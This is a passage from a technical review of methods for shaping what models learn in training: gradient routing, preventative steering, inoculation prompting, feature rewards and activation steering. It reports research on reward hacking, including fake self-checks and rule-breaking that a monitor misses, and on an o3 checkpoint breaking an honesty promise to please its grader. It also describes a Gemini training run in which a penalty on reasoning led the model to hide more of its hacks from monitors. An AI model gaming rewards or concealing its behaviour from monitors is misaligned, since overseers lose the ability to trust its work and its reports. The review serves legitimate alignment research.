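where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

Each set of documents has to describe two opposed preferences because, in the first experiments, models often inferred from documents describing only one party's preference that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader could therefore simply have been trying to please users. The team checked the improved method on models it had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party each time.

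They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

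| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy had broken the promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completing the task did not make it less honest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

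This is good evidence that the model became more sensitive to its grader during training. It does not test the prediction about variety, because the team compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks. The increase also may not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so it is not yet clear which features of training made o3 more reward-seeking.

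## Choosing what each training update changes

Developers can choose a training example, but in ordinary training they can't choose which of its lessons the model learns. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Developers could rewrite the texts in plain English, but this kind of fix is harder when the unwanted lesson is subtle or runs through the whole dataset. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the examples and change what the model learns from them.

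### Several lessons in one example

To find out what the pirate text teaches, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, and gives each feature i the score

Aᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ αᵢ,ₜ · ⟨φᵢ, gₜ⟩

Here T is the number of tokens, gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at token t, φᵢ is the feature's direction, and αᵢ,ₜ is the feature's activation at that token. The inner product ⟨φᵢ, gₜ⟩ measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction.

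Suppose a text has two tokens with inner products of −0.5 and −0.1, and the feature's activations on them are 2 and 0. The score is (2 × −0.5 + 0 × −0.1) / 2 = −0.5. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative score means training on the text pushes the model to express the feature more strongly. The second token contributes nothing because the feature is inactive there, so the score can miss a text's tendency to switch on a feature that is currently off.

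In the pirate text, the method picked out features for maths and for pirate speech. It also picked out features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with maths or pirate speech.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, looked for weight changes that many training examples share, without a predefined list of features. The method computes each training example's gradient and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. On 5,000 examples used to fine-tune Google's small Gemma-3 4B model, the clearest of the 500 directions corresponded to kinds of task, such as simple arithmetic and correcting grammar. Moving the weights along the direction for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way reduced it to zero. But only 43 of the directions came from examples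 whose gradients were even modestly similar, and the rest were mostly noise or broad mixtures.

Researchers can also try to predict what a dataset will teach a model before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues studied preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They checked which groups of features were more common in the preferred answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured which groups became more common in its answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for responses to particular kinds of prompt. The analysis also showed that this widely used dataset contained examples that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

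### Deleting a direction from the gradient

Once researchers have found the pirate direction, an obvious idea is to remove it from every update. This is cruder than it sounds, because features often overlap. Let m and p be directions of length 1 for maths and pirate speech, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, and suppose the gradient is g = m + p. (The sign doesn't matter for this example.) Its component along maths is

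g · m = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

By symmetry, its component along pirate speech is also 1.6. Projecting out pirate speech means subtracting that component:

g′ = g − 1.6p = m − 0.6p.

The new gradient has no component along p, as intended. But its component along maths is now

g′ · m = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64,

so the update has lost 60% of its push towards maths. Some of that push came from the pirate lesson, which happened to point partly the same way. But even the maths lesson's own contribution has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

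Goodfire also objects that if the model needs a concept to predict the data, deleting one direction for that concept will eventually lead the model to learn another way to express it during training. This objection would apply even if the directions did not overlap.

In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to ordinary questions. Another language model then scored how "evil" the result was from 0 to 100. After one pass through the data, the score was 89.6 when they removed the gradient's component along the "evil" direction at every layer and token, compared with 90.0 without this change.

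Reversing the component so that it always pushed away from "evil" worked much better. The score was only 0.5, while doing the same along a random direction had almost no effect. So the direction matters, but setting its component to zero is not enough. Forced reversal isn't practical either, because the model's answers became incoherent if it continued for more than one pass. The experiment also doesn't show how else the model became "evil" when the researchers set the component to zero.

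### Supplying the trait from outside

Another approach is to give the model the unwanted trait temporarily, so that its weights have less reason to learn it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one version, *preventative steering*, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers first have a model answer questions with the trait and without it, and subtract the average activations:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

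This is a *steering vector*, and adding it to the activations makes the trait more likely. During fine-tuning, they add it to the residual stream at some layer,

h̃ = h + εv,

where ε sets the strength. When training ends, they take it away. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, the model no longer has to shift along v to fit the data, because the vector has already made that shift.

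A toy example with one number shows how this could work. Suppose the model's trait level, h, starts at 1 and the training texts match a level of 5. If the loss is ½(h + ε − 5)², training changes h by an amount proportional to 5 − h − ε.

| Strength ε | First push on h | Trait level h after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |

With ε = 4, the vector supplies exactly the increase needed to fit the data, so h doesn't change. With ε = 6, it supplies too much, so training pushes the model's own trait level below where it started. A real network can express a trait in many ways, so its results are unlikely to be this exact.

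*Inoculation prompting*, proposed in October 2025 by two groups led by Nevan Wichers and Daniel Tan, does something similar with words. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to each example asking the model to show the unwanted trait, for instance by telling it to be a malicious assistant. They leave the instruction out after training.

Bhalla and colleagues describe both methods as ways of "explaining away" a trait. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the best possible result is

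π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the reward favours a trait by accident, training raises the probability of answers with that trait. A vector or an instruction can raise it beforehand, in π₀, which leaves less for the weights to learn. The team tested this by altering 5% of the training data to teach Llama-3.1-8B one of five traits, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Both methods made the traits much less common, though how much depended on the trait.

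#### How the two methods compare

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To test whether a model could still learn something harmless from the same texts, they also made a version of the malicious data with every answer in capital letters. They then set both methods to strengths that let the model learn about half of the capitalisation.

| | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
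|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score after moderately malicious data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| "Evil" score after strongly malicious data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Text in capitals after the capitalised data | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Initial push towards "evil" (cosine) | 0.012 | −0.021 | 0.002 |
| Average loss on the malicious answers | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |

Stronger settings almost completely prevented the trait, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. That would be a problem for the pirate text, where the goal is for the model to learn one lesson without the other.

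The last two rows suggest that the methods work differently. Preventative steering reversed the initial push along the trait direction and, at this strength, made the malicious answers harder to predict, which resembles the toy case with ε = 6. The inoculation prompts brought the push close to zero and made the answers easier to predict, which fits the idea of explaining the trait away. Neither account is complete, because removing the gradient's component along the trait direction weakened but did not eliminate the protection from preventative steering, and it made no difference to inoculation prompting.

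Preventative steering can also remove a trait that a model already has. The team first trained a model to be strongly "evil", then trained it further on the same kind of data. Its evil score ended up 61 points lower with preventative steering than without protection, but less than one point lower with inoculation prompting, which used prompts drawn at random from a set of three. In a test with a milder starting model, using one fixed inoculation prompt worked better, but lowered the score by only about 5 points, compared with 28 for preventative steering.

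The protection seems to depend on the content of the vector or prompt. Random vectors and neutral prompts left at least 95% of the trait in place. Even a suitable vector can fail, though. Preventative steering lowered the score for inventing facts only from 99.3 to 86.0. Neither method is always better, but on Llama-3.1-8B the "evil" score was 55.8 after preventative steering and 0.9 after inoculation prompting.

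A model can also learn an unwanted behaviour yet score low on it under ordinary conditions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), from Tan's group, describes models trained on insecure computer code with a prompt that called them malicious. They behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The models had evidently learned to behave badly in certain contexts, so they might still do so in a context that nobody tested.

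### Gradient routing

*Gradient routing* lets the model learn the unwanted lesson, but confines it to a part of the network that the developers can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a region of the network, such as some extra MLP neurons.
2. Label at least some of the training examples that teach the unwanted lesson.
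3. Run every example through the whole network as usual.
4. When computing the update for a labelled example, block the gradient everywhere except in the region.
5. After training, delete the region, and if necessary train briefly on good data to repair the damage.

The fourth step needs only one extra line of code. Let m be a mask, a list of ones and zeros with an entry for each activation in a layer. In outline, the program is

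```
for each layer:
    a = layer(h)
    h = m * a + (1 - m) * stop(a)
```

The function `stop` returns its input unchanged, but the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The two terms always add up to `a`, so the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction. It only affects the backward pass, where only activations with a mask of 1 pass the gradient back.

A small example shows why the method can work even when many labels are missing. Suppose a network's output on texts with the unwanted trait is u + v, where u and v are weights and v is in the region to be deleted. The target output for these texts is 1, both weights start at 0, the loss is ½(u + v − 1)², and the step size is 0.5.

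| Training | u | v | Output after deleting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two steps with labels, updating only v | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same two steps, then one without a label | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The unlabelled example in the last row updates both weights, but v already accounts for most of the trait by then. Little error is left to change u, so u ends up at 0.125 instead of 0.5. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. It is the main reason to route labelled examples instead of removing them, since removing them does nothing about the examples that the labels missed.

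#### Results in pretraining

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In another experiment, they trained a model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to continue stories about forests. When some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed the ability better than leaving the labelled ones out of training. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage increased as they routed more data.

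They then routed the training updates from 20 virology-related words to one region of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting that region damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training. They also retrained it on two virology texts to see whether the knowledge would come back. Afterwards, its loss was higher than the original model's by 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on ordinary web text. The gap was nearly as large when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

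The original mask blocks gradients at the activations, which disrupts learning in earlier layers and still lets labelled data change some weights outside the region. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the gradient normally, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the region. It also switches the region off for some data known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

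They tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. The leakage was smaller in larger models, at least between 8 million and 64 million parameters.

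In a test on Wikipedia with more realistic label errors, researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters. At any given level of other knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method required about 5% more computation. Relearning the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for the most strictly filtered model, but only 50 for a model treated with a common method of removing knowledge after training.

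In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off for different users, so one training run replaces five runs on differently filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave results close to those of filtering the data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar mask to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. The mask makes hazardous text update designated MLPs, which developers can remove.

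### Routing unintended strategies

A topic such as virology is easier to label than a heuristic. A common problem in reinforcement learning is *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Developers can detect this with a *monitor*, such as a second model or a keyword search, and take away the reward. But the monitor will miss some cases, and the penalty then teaches the model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

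Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, therefore use the monitor only to decide where the model learns. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original weights and adds two small sets of neurons to every MLP, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. It treats the model's attempts at a task differently depending on what the monitor finds.

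| Attempt | Adapters in use | Update to the retain adapter | Update to the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor finds nothing | Both | Normal | Normal |
| The monitor finds a hack | Both | None | Doubled |
| Separate task that does not allow hacking | Retain only | Normal | None |

The third row prepares the retain adapter to work alone, because the developers delete the forget adapter after training.

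The main test used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number and return both a solution and a program to check it. It earns full reward if the solution passes its own check, so it can cheat by returning a check that always passes, dropping the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier problem. The researchers' monitor caught every case of the first trick and no cases of the other two.

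With no intervention, the model used the first trick on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that trick but broke the rule about repeated numbers on about 26% of attempts. The monitor flagged none of these attempts. With GRAFT, the model used the first trick on up to 38% of attempts during training, and deleting the forget adapter then brought all kinds of hacking close to zero. The resulting model's success rate on a version of the puzzle that doesn't allow hacking was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the routing was necessary for removing the hacking.

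The first trick already earned full reward, so the model had little reason to look for tricks the monitor couldn't see. GRAFT might not have this advantage elsewhere. In six simpler environments, a much smaller model did use undetectable hacks during training, and deleting the forget adapter still reduced them more than any other method did. Ward and colleagues suggest absorption as one explanation but say their evidence for it is weak.

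On the arithmetic puzzle, preventative steering and inoculation prompting both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles with either method than with GRAFT. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

In a larger test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on data with every hack removed cheated on about 30% of tasks. Ignoring such an instruction doesn't necessarily make a model better, but the result shows how strong GRAFT's effect was. Without the prompt, the cheating rate was below about 5% for nearly every method, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks than the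 GRAFT model. These comparisons are uncertain because the researchers trained one model per method and tested it on 99 tasks.

GRAFT can lose useful skills, because unflagged attempts update both adapters and some of what they teach may be lost when the forget adapter is deleted. Training can also fail if the model comes to hack on every attempt, since it then has no honest attempts to learn from. Deleting the forget adapter won't remove unknown hacks if they have little in common with what it learned from the known ones. The researchers also chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, so their results don't show how often developers would need the method.

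### Updating only a chosen circuit

Gradient routing sets in advance which part of a model will learn something. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a three-stage method that finds the part of a trained model that already supports correct reasoning and updates only that part.

First, they find the point where a solution goes wrong. They choose a maths problem that the model solves on some attempts but not others. Then they give the model longer and longer beginnings of an incorrect solution, each time letting it finish with its most likely continuation. The *pivotal token* is the first one that makes the final answer wrong. (If the model's most likely solution was already wrong, they look for the token that makes it right.) In one problem, some of the girls and some of the boys in a class are absent. The model had correctly noted that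 6 girls were absent and continued with "but". It went on to the right answer if the next word was "the" and to a wrong one if it was "no".

Next, they look for the components that favour the right word. They give each MLP neuron and each part of an attention head a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiply its output by 1 + mᵢ, so a value of 1 doubles the output. They then adjust these numbers to minimise

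L = −(logit of the right word − logit of the wrong word) + λ · Σᵢ mᵢ.

The first part rewards components that help the right word when amplified, and the second keeps the number of selected components small. Finally, the researchers update only the weights of those components to increase the same difference between the two logits.

They tested four models on GSM-Symbolic, which contains school maths problems. To see whether choosing a circuit helped, they also trained every component of each model on the same pivotal tokens. The last column gives results for LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added to the model. They trained LoRA on a larger set of ordinary problems. Gains are in percentage points.

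| Model | Accuracy before | Share of components selected | Gain, updating only these | Gain, updating any component | Gain with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Most of the gain from updating these few components seems to come from the pivotal tokens, because updating any component worked about as well. Choosing the token more simply, by taking the first word where the two solutions differ, gave smaller gains in every model.

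A small update is also meant to preserve the model's other abilities. On tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, the scores of the models in the table changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, both when the researchers updated only the selected components and when they let any component change. Restricting the update helped in one case with the simpler way of choosing tokens, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4 points on a trivia test without the restriction and only 0.4 with it.

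These results show that a small circuit can be enough to improve performance, but not that the circuit computes the intended abstraction. The method selects any component that raises the right word's score, whether the component follows the story or a narrower rule. The test doesn't distinguish well between the two either, because its problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems.

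## Rewarding a model's internal features

Researchers can also use a model's internals to decide how much to reward an answer. This is useful when answers take a lot of work to check. Software can test a sum or a computer program, but checking a biography means looking up every fact in it, and reinforcement learning needs a huge number of such judgments. If the model's activations already differ between true and false statements, a probe could supply the judgments with little work.

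Goodfire, which developed the gradient attribution used on the pirate text, tried this on *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied the method, which they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards, to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

### From probes to a reward

To get training data for the probes, the team first had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It found 65% supported, 23% unsupported and the rest unclear. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded most of those repairs. The team used these labels to train four probes.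 One finds the claims in a text, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions.

Reinforcement learning then repeats five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the answer. From the copy's activations, the first two probes find the claims and estimate the probability that each is false.
3. If the probability is at least 0.7, the claim may be selected for repair. The model receives a separate prompt saying that a grader has flagged the claim, and it can maintain, correct or retract it. It makes 32 attempts.
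4. The frozen copy processes each attempt, and the correction or retraction probe estimates the probability p that the attempt resolved the error.
5. The update makes attempts more likely if they earned more than the average for that claim.

Suppose the model wrote that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1912. A good correction would say that the year was 1911, and a good retraction would say that the model is unsure of the year. Retractions are much easier. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions were good, but only 15% of its corrections. A model rewarded equally for both might learn to retract everything, so the researchers made retractions worth less:

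reward for a correction = clip(p)

reward for a retraction = 0.65 · clip(p − λ)

Here clip keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty λ starts at 0 and changes at each step by 0.2 · (r − 0.4), where r is the current share of retractions, so it rises when retractions exceed 40%. With λ = 0, a retraction with p = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.585, more than a correction with p = 0.5. If λ rises to 0.3, the same retraction receives 0.39, less than the correction.

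The probes assess only whether an attempt resolves the error, so the original model also checks the text for other faults. Unreadable attempts receive a reward of −0.2, and vague ones receive 0. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

### What the 58% includes

The probes can also be used after training, while the model answers questions. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs. The system finds the most common type of repair and picks the one of that type with the highest probe score. It inserts that repair into the answer, and the model continues writing. On 999 questions not used in training, this reduced the hallucination rate by 58% compared with the original model.

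The reduction was much smaller without the full system:

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Trained model, counting its repairs but leaving them out of the answer | 31% |
| Original model, with probes and inserted repairs | roughly 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and the best of 32 repairs inserted | 58% |

The third row involves no reinforcement learning. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 come from the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer. A model that has just corrected itself is less likely to build on the error, and may become more careful in general. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about the paper, reports that this effect already accounted for 24.9 points with the original model. The 10% in the first row is the clearest measure of how training on feature rewards changed the model itself.

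The full system still missed many errors. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the trained model, the probes caught about 56. The model then corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and handled 24 badly. A retraction counts as a success even though the reader still doesn't learn the right fact. About 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false. Gemini graded both these results and the probes' training data, so a consistent mistake in its grading could affect both, although the team also audited its judgments by hand.

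Prasad and colleagues found few unwanted side effects. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model's scores were within about one percentage point of the original's, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to make fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. When repairs were inserted into answers, the number of claims fell to about 59, and in rare cases repeated repairs made the rest of an answer degenerate.

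The probes also chose repairs better than Gemma did when prompted to rate them from 1 to 10. When the original model wrote 256 candidates for each error, choosing with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more errors. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain information about repair quality that the model can't report when asked. But the correction probe was trained on about 490,000 graded examples, while Gemma was only prompted. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same grades would be a fairer test of what it can report.

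### Why the copy is frozen

Let y be an answer, h₀(y) the frozen copy's activations when it processes that answer, and g the probe. The reward is

R = g(h₀(y)).

In this formula, the current weights of the model in training affect the reward only through the answers it writes. If the probe used that model's own activations, the reward would be g(h(y)), and h would change during training. The reward could then rise because the answers had improved or because the model represented the same answers differently. Freezing the copy rules out the second possibility, but it doesn't guarantee better answers, since the probe may overrate some bad ones.

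The frozen copy also limits what this method can do about heuristics, because the reward, like an ordinary one, depends only on the answer and not on how the model produced it. A reward for using the intended mechanism would have to depend on the activations of the model being trained, and training on that reward could change the representation.

The probes never scored the new model's activations during training, but training might still have made them useless on those activations. To check, the team used the reward probes to choose repairs, running them first on the original model's activations and then on the trained model's. The success rates were almost identical. This supports using a probe first as a reward and later as a monitor, but it comes from one training run of 360 steps. The run also penalized the model for moving far from a recent version of itself, which may have helped to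 preserve its representations. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change it.

### A feature reward that did not help a robot

A probe can serve as a reward if its readings stay accurate on the answers the model produces as it is trained toward a higher score. The probe doesn't have to show that the model uses the property it reads. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a case where a feature reward failed to improve results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

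The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Octo-Base, a robot-control model, which they ran in simulation. Some of the autoencoder's features tracked the task and the robot's stage in it, and in a small pilot these features were associated with success. The researchers then had the model propose several short action sequences and chose the one with the highest feature reward. The chosen sequences had much higher feature rewards than random ones, but the robot completed fewer tasks.

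| How the robot's actions were chosen | Successes in four episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling procedure, without re-ranking | 3 |
| Highest feature reward | 1 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 |
| At random | 1 |

Random choice did just as badly, so the drop in performance probably came from how the researchers re-ranked the actions, not from pursuing the feature reward. The reward gave no useful guidance about which actions to choose. With only four episodes and no training on this reward, the study can't show what longer optimisation would do. But it does show that a feature can be interpretable and associated with success, yet still be useless for choosing actions.

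Prasad and colleagues also used internal signals to choose among candidates, and got better results than the robot experiment. One likely reason is that their probes were trained on graded repairs to predict the outcome the researchers wanted, while the robot's features came from a tool trained only to reconstruct activations. The tasks also differ, since each action the robot takes changes the situation in which it must choose the next one.

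### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text, much as they check activations, for signs of misbehaviour that the answer doesn't show. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning.

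Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model's training. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. Yet solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So a 61% fall in the use of hacking terms doesn't necessarily mean that the model openly discussed 61% fewer hacks. Either way, a developer who counted those terms would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

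In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, though one small pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, mentions the result and observes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, but it is unknown whether the two are related.

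A frozen grader would not have prevented this. In Goodfire's experiment, the rewarded text was the repair itself, so text that scored better was usually what the developers wanted. In Google's experiment, part of the penalty applied to the model's account of what it was doing, which a model can change without changing what it does.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the methods they use to check the model, whether those methods read its reasoning or its activations. Training on a detector can make it unreliable, and developers would then lose it where they most need it. Following this rule means giving up signals that can be useful for training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that adding a monitor of the written reasoning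 to the reward could produce more capable and better aligned agents, as long as the optimisation was light.

One reply is that the rule does not fully protect the detectors either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes toy tasks in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning something in its output. The model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. If training on outputs can spoil a detector, the choice is between different amounts of pressure on the detector, and one has to measure the damage in each case. Goodfire also cites its own experiment, in which the model's behaviour changed far more easily than its representations and the probes continued to work.

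Mowshowitz's side can answer that a detector may be damaged without anyone noticing. Goodfire could tell that its probes still worked because it could check Gemma's claims on the web, but nobody has an equally good check for whether a model is hiding its intentions. The result on hallucinations therefore supports using a probe where an independent check exists, but is much weaker evidence for using one where the probe is the only check.

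Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes a position between the two. He accepts the simple argument against using interpretability signals to train language models, but he thinks the technique could work in a system with a different structure. His example is human compassion. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world. Yet this reward doesn't normally teach people to believe that their friends are fine.

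Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, the value of a plan is

V(plan) = w · b(plan),

where b lists what the person believes about the plan and w is how much they care about each item. Errors in prediction change b, and rewards change w. If a signal read from b affects the reward, learning from the reward changes what the person wants but leaves b alone. A language model has no such division, because the same training update can change how it represents a situation and what it does about it.

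Byrnes offers this as a defence of research on such systems and does not promise that they would be safe. The separation blocks only the direct route. If the system happens to come across a bad plan that the detector misses, the reward will still reinforce it. He also notes that human compassion is less reliable in practice than this account suggests. For language models, one idea is to use gradient routing to apply rewards from interpretability tools only to the parameters responsible for desires. But language models may not have such parameters, and developers may not be able to create them without making the model less capable. Goodfire's frozen copy provides a small part of the separation, since the reward can't alter the network that the probe reads, but it doesn't protect the beliefs of the model in training.

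Goodfire proposes a different compromise, training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer can use far more to examine a finished model. For instance, sparse autoencoders might guide the training. The final test might use activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate the model at length. This would keep part of Mowshowitz's rule, since the testing tools would never affect the training.

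How well this works depends on how different the tools are. If two tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent things, training that spoils one may spoil both. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and says all solutions of this kind are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them to train a frontier model. Its own experiment is only weak evidence for the split. The probes that detect false claims still worked after training rewarded the repair probes' scores, but all four probes are similar and read the same one or two layers.

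Developers would also have to keep the test tools out of training, and they have already failed to keep written reasoning out of it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that such errors could make safety tests misleading just when developers depend on them. It suggests reading a random sample of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, a sample of 100 would miss all of them with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Developers could also change the reasoning, and nothing else, in many episodes and check whether the reward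 changes.

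## Redirecting a trained model by changing its activations

Most of the methods so far change a model's weights during training. Researchers can also change its activations while it runs, instead of its weights. This takes little or no training, and they can undo it at any time. It can't supply a computation the model never learned, so it is most useful when the model has already learned the intended one but something else determines the output.

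### Steering vectors

*Activation steering* adds a steering vector v to the residual stream h, as preventative steering does, but while people use the model instead of during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + αv

A negative strength α makes the behaviour less likely.

Researchers usually find v as before, by subtracting one average activation from another. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes this as v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average for texts that express a concept and μ₋ is the average for texts that don't.

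Suppose activations have only two numbers, one for joy and one for informality. Two joyful texts give (4, 3) and (6, 1), with a mean of (5, 2). Two neutral texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). Then

v = (5, 2) − (1, 1) = (4, 1).

If a new text has h = (1, 0), steering with α = 0.5 moves h to (3, 0.5). The new activation represents more joy, but also slightly more informality, because the joyful examples happened to be informal too. With α = 3 the result is (13, 3), which is far outside the range of the examples, and the later layers may not handle it well.

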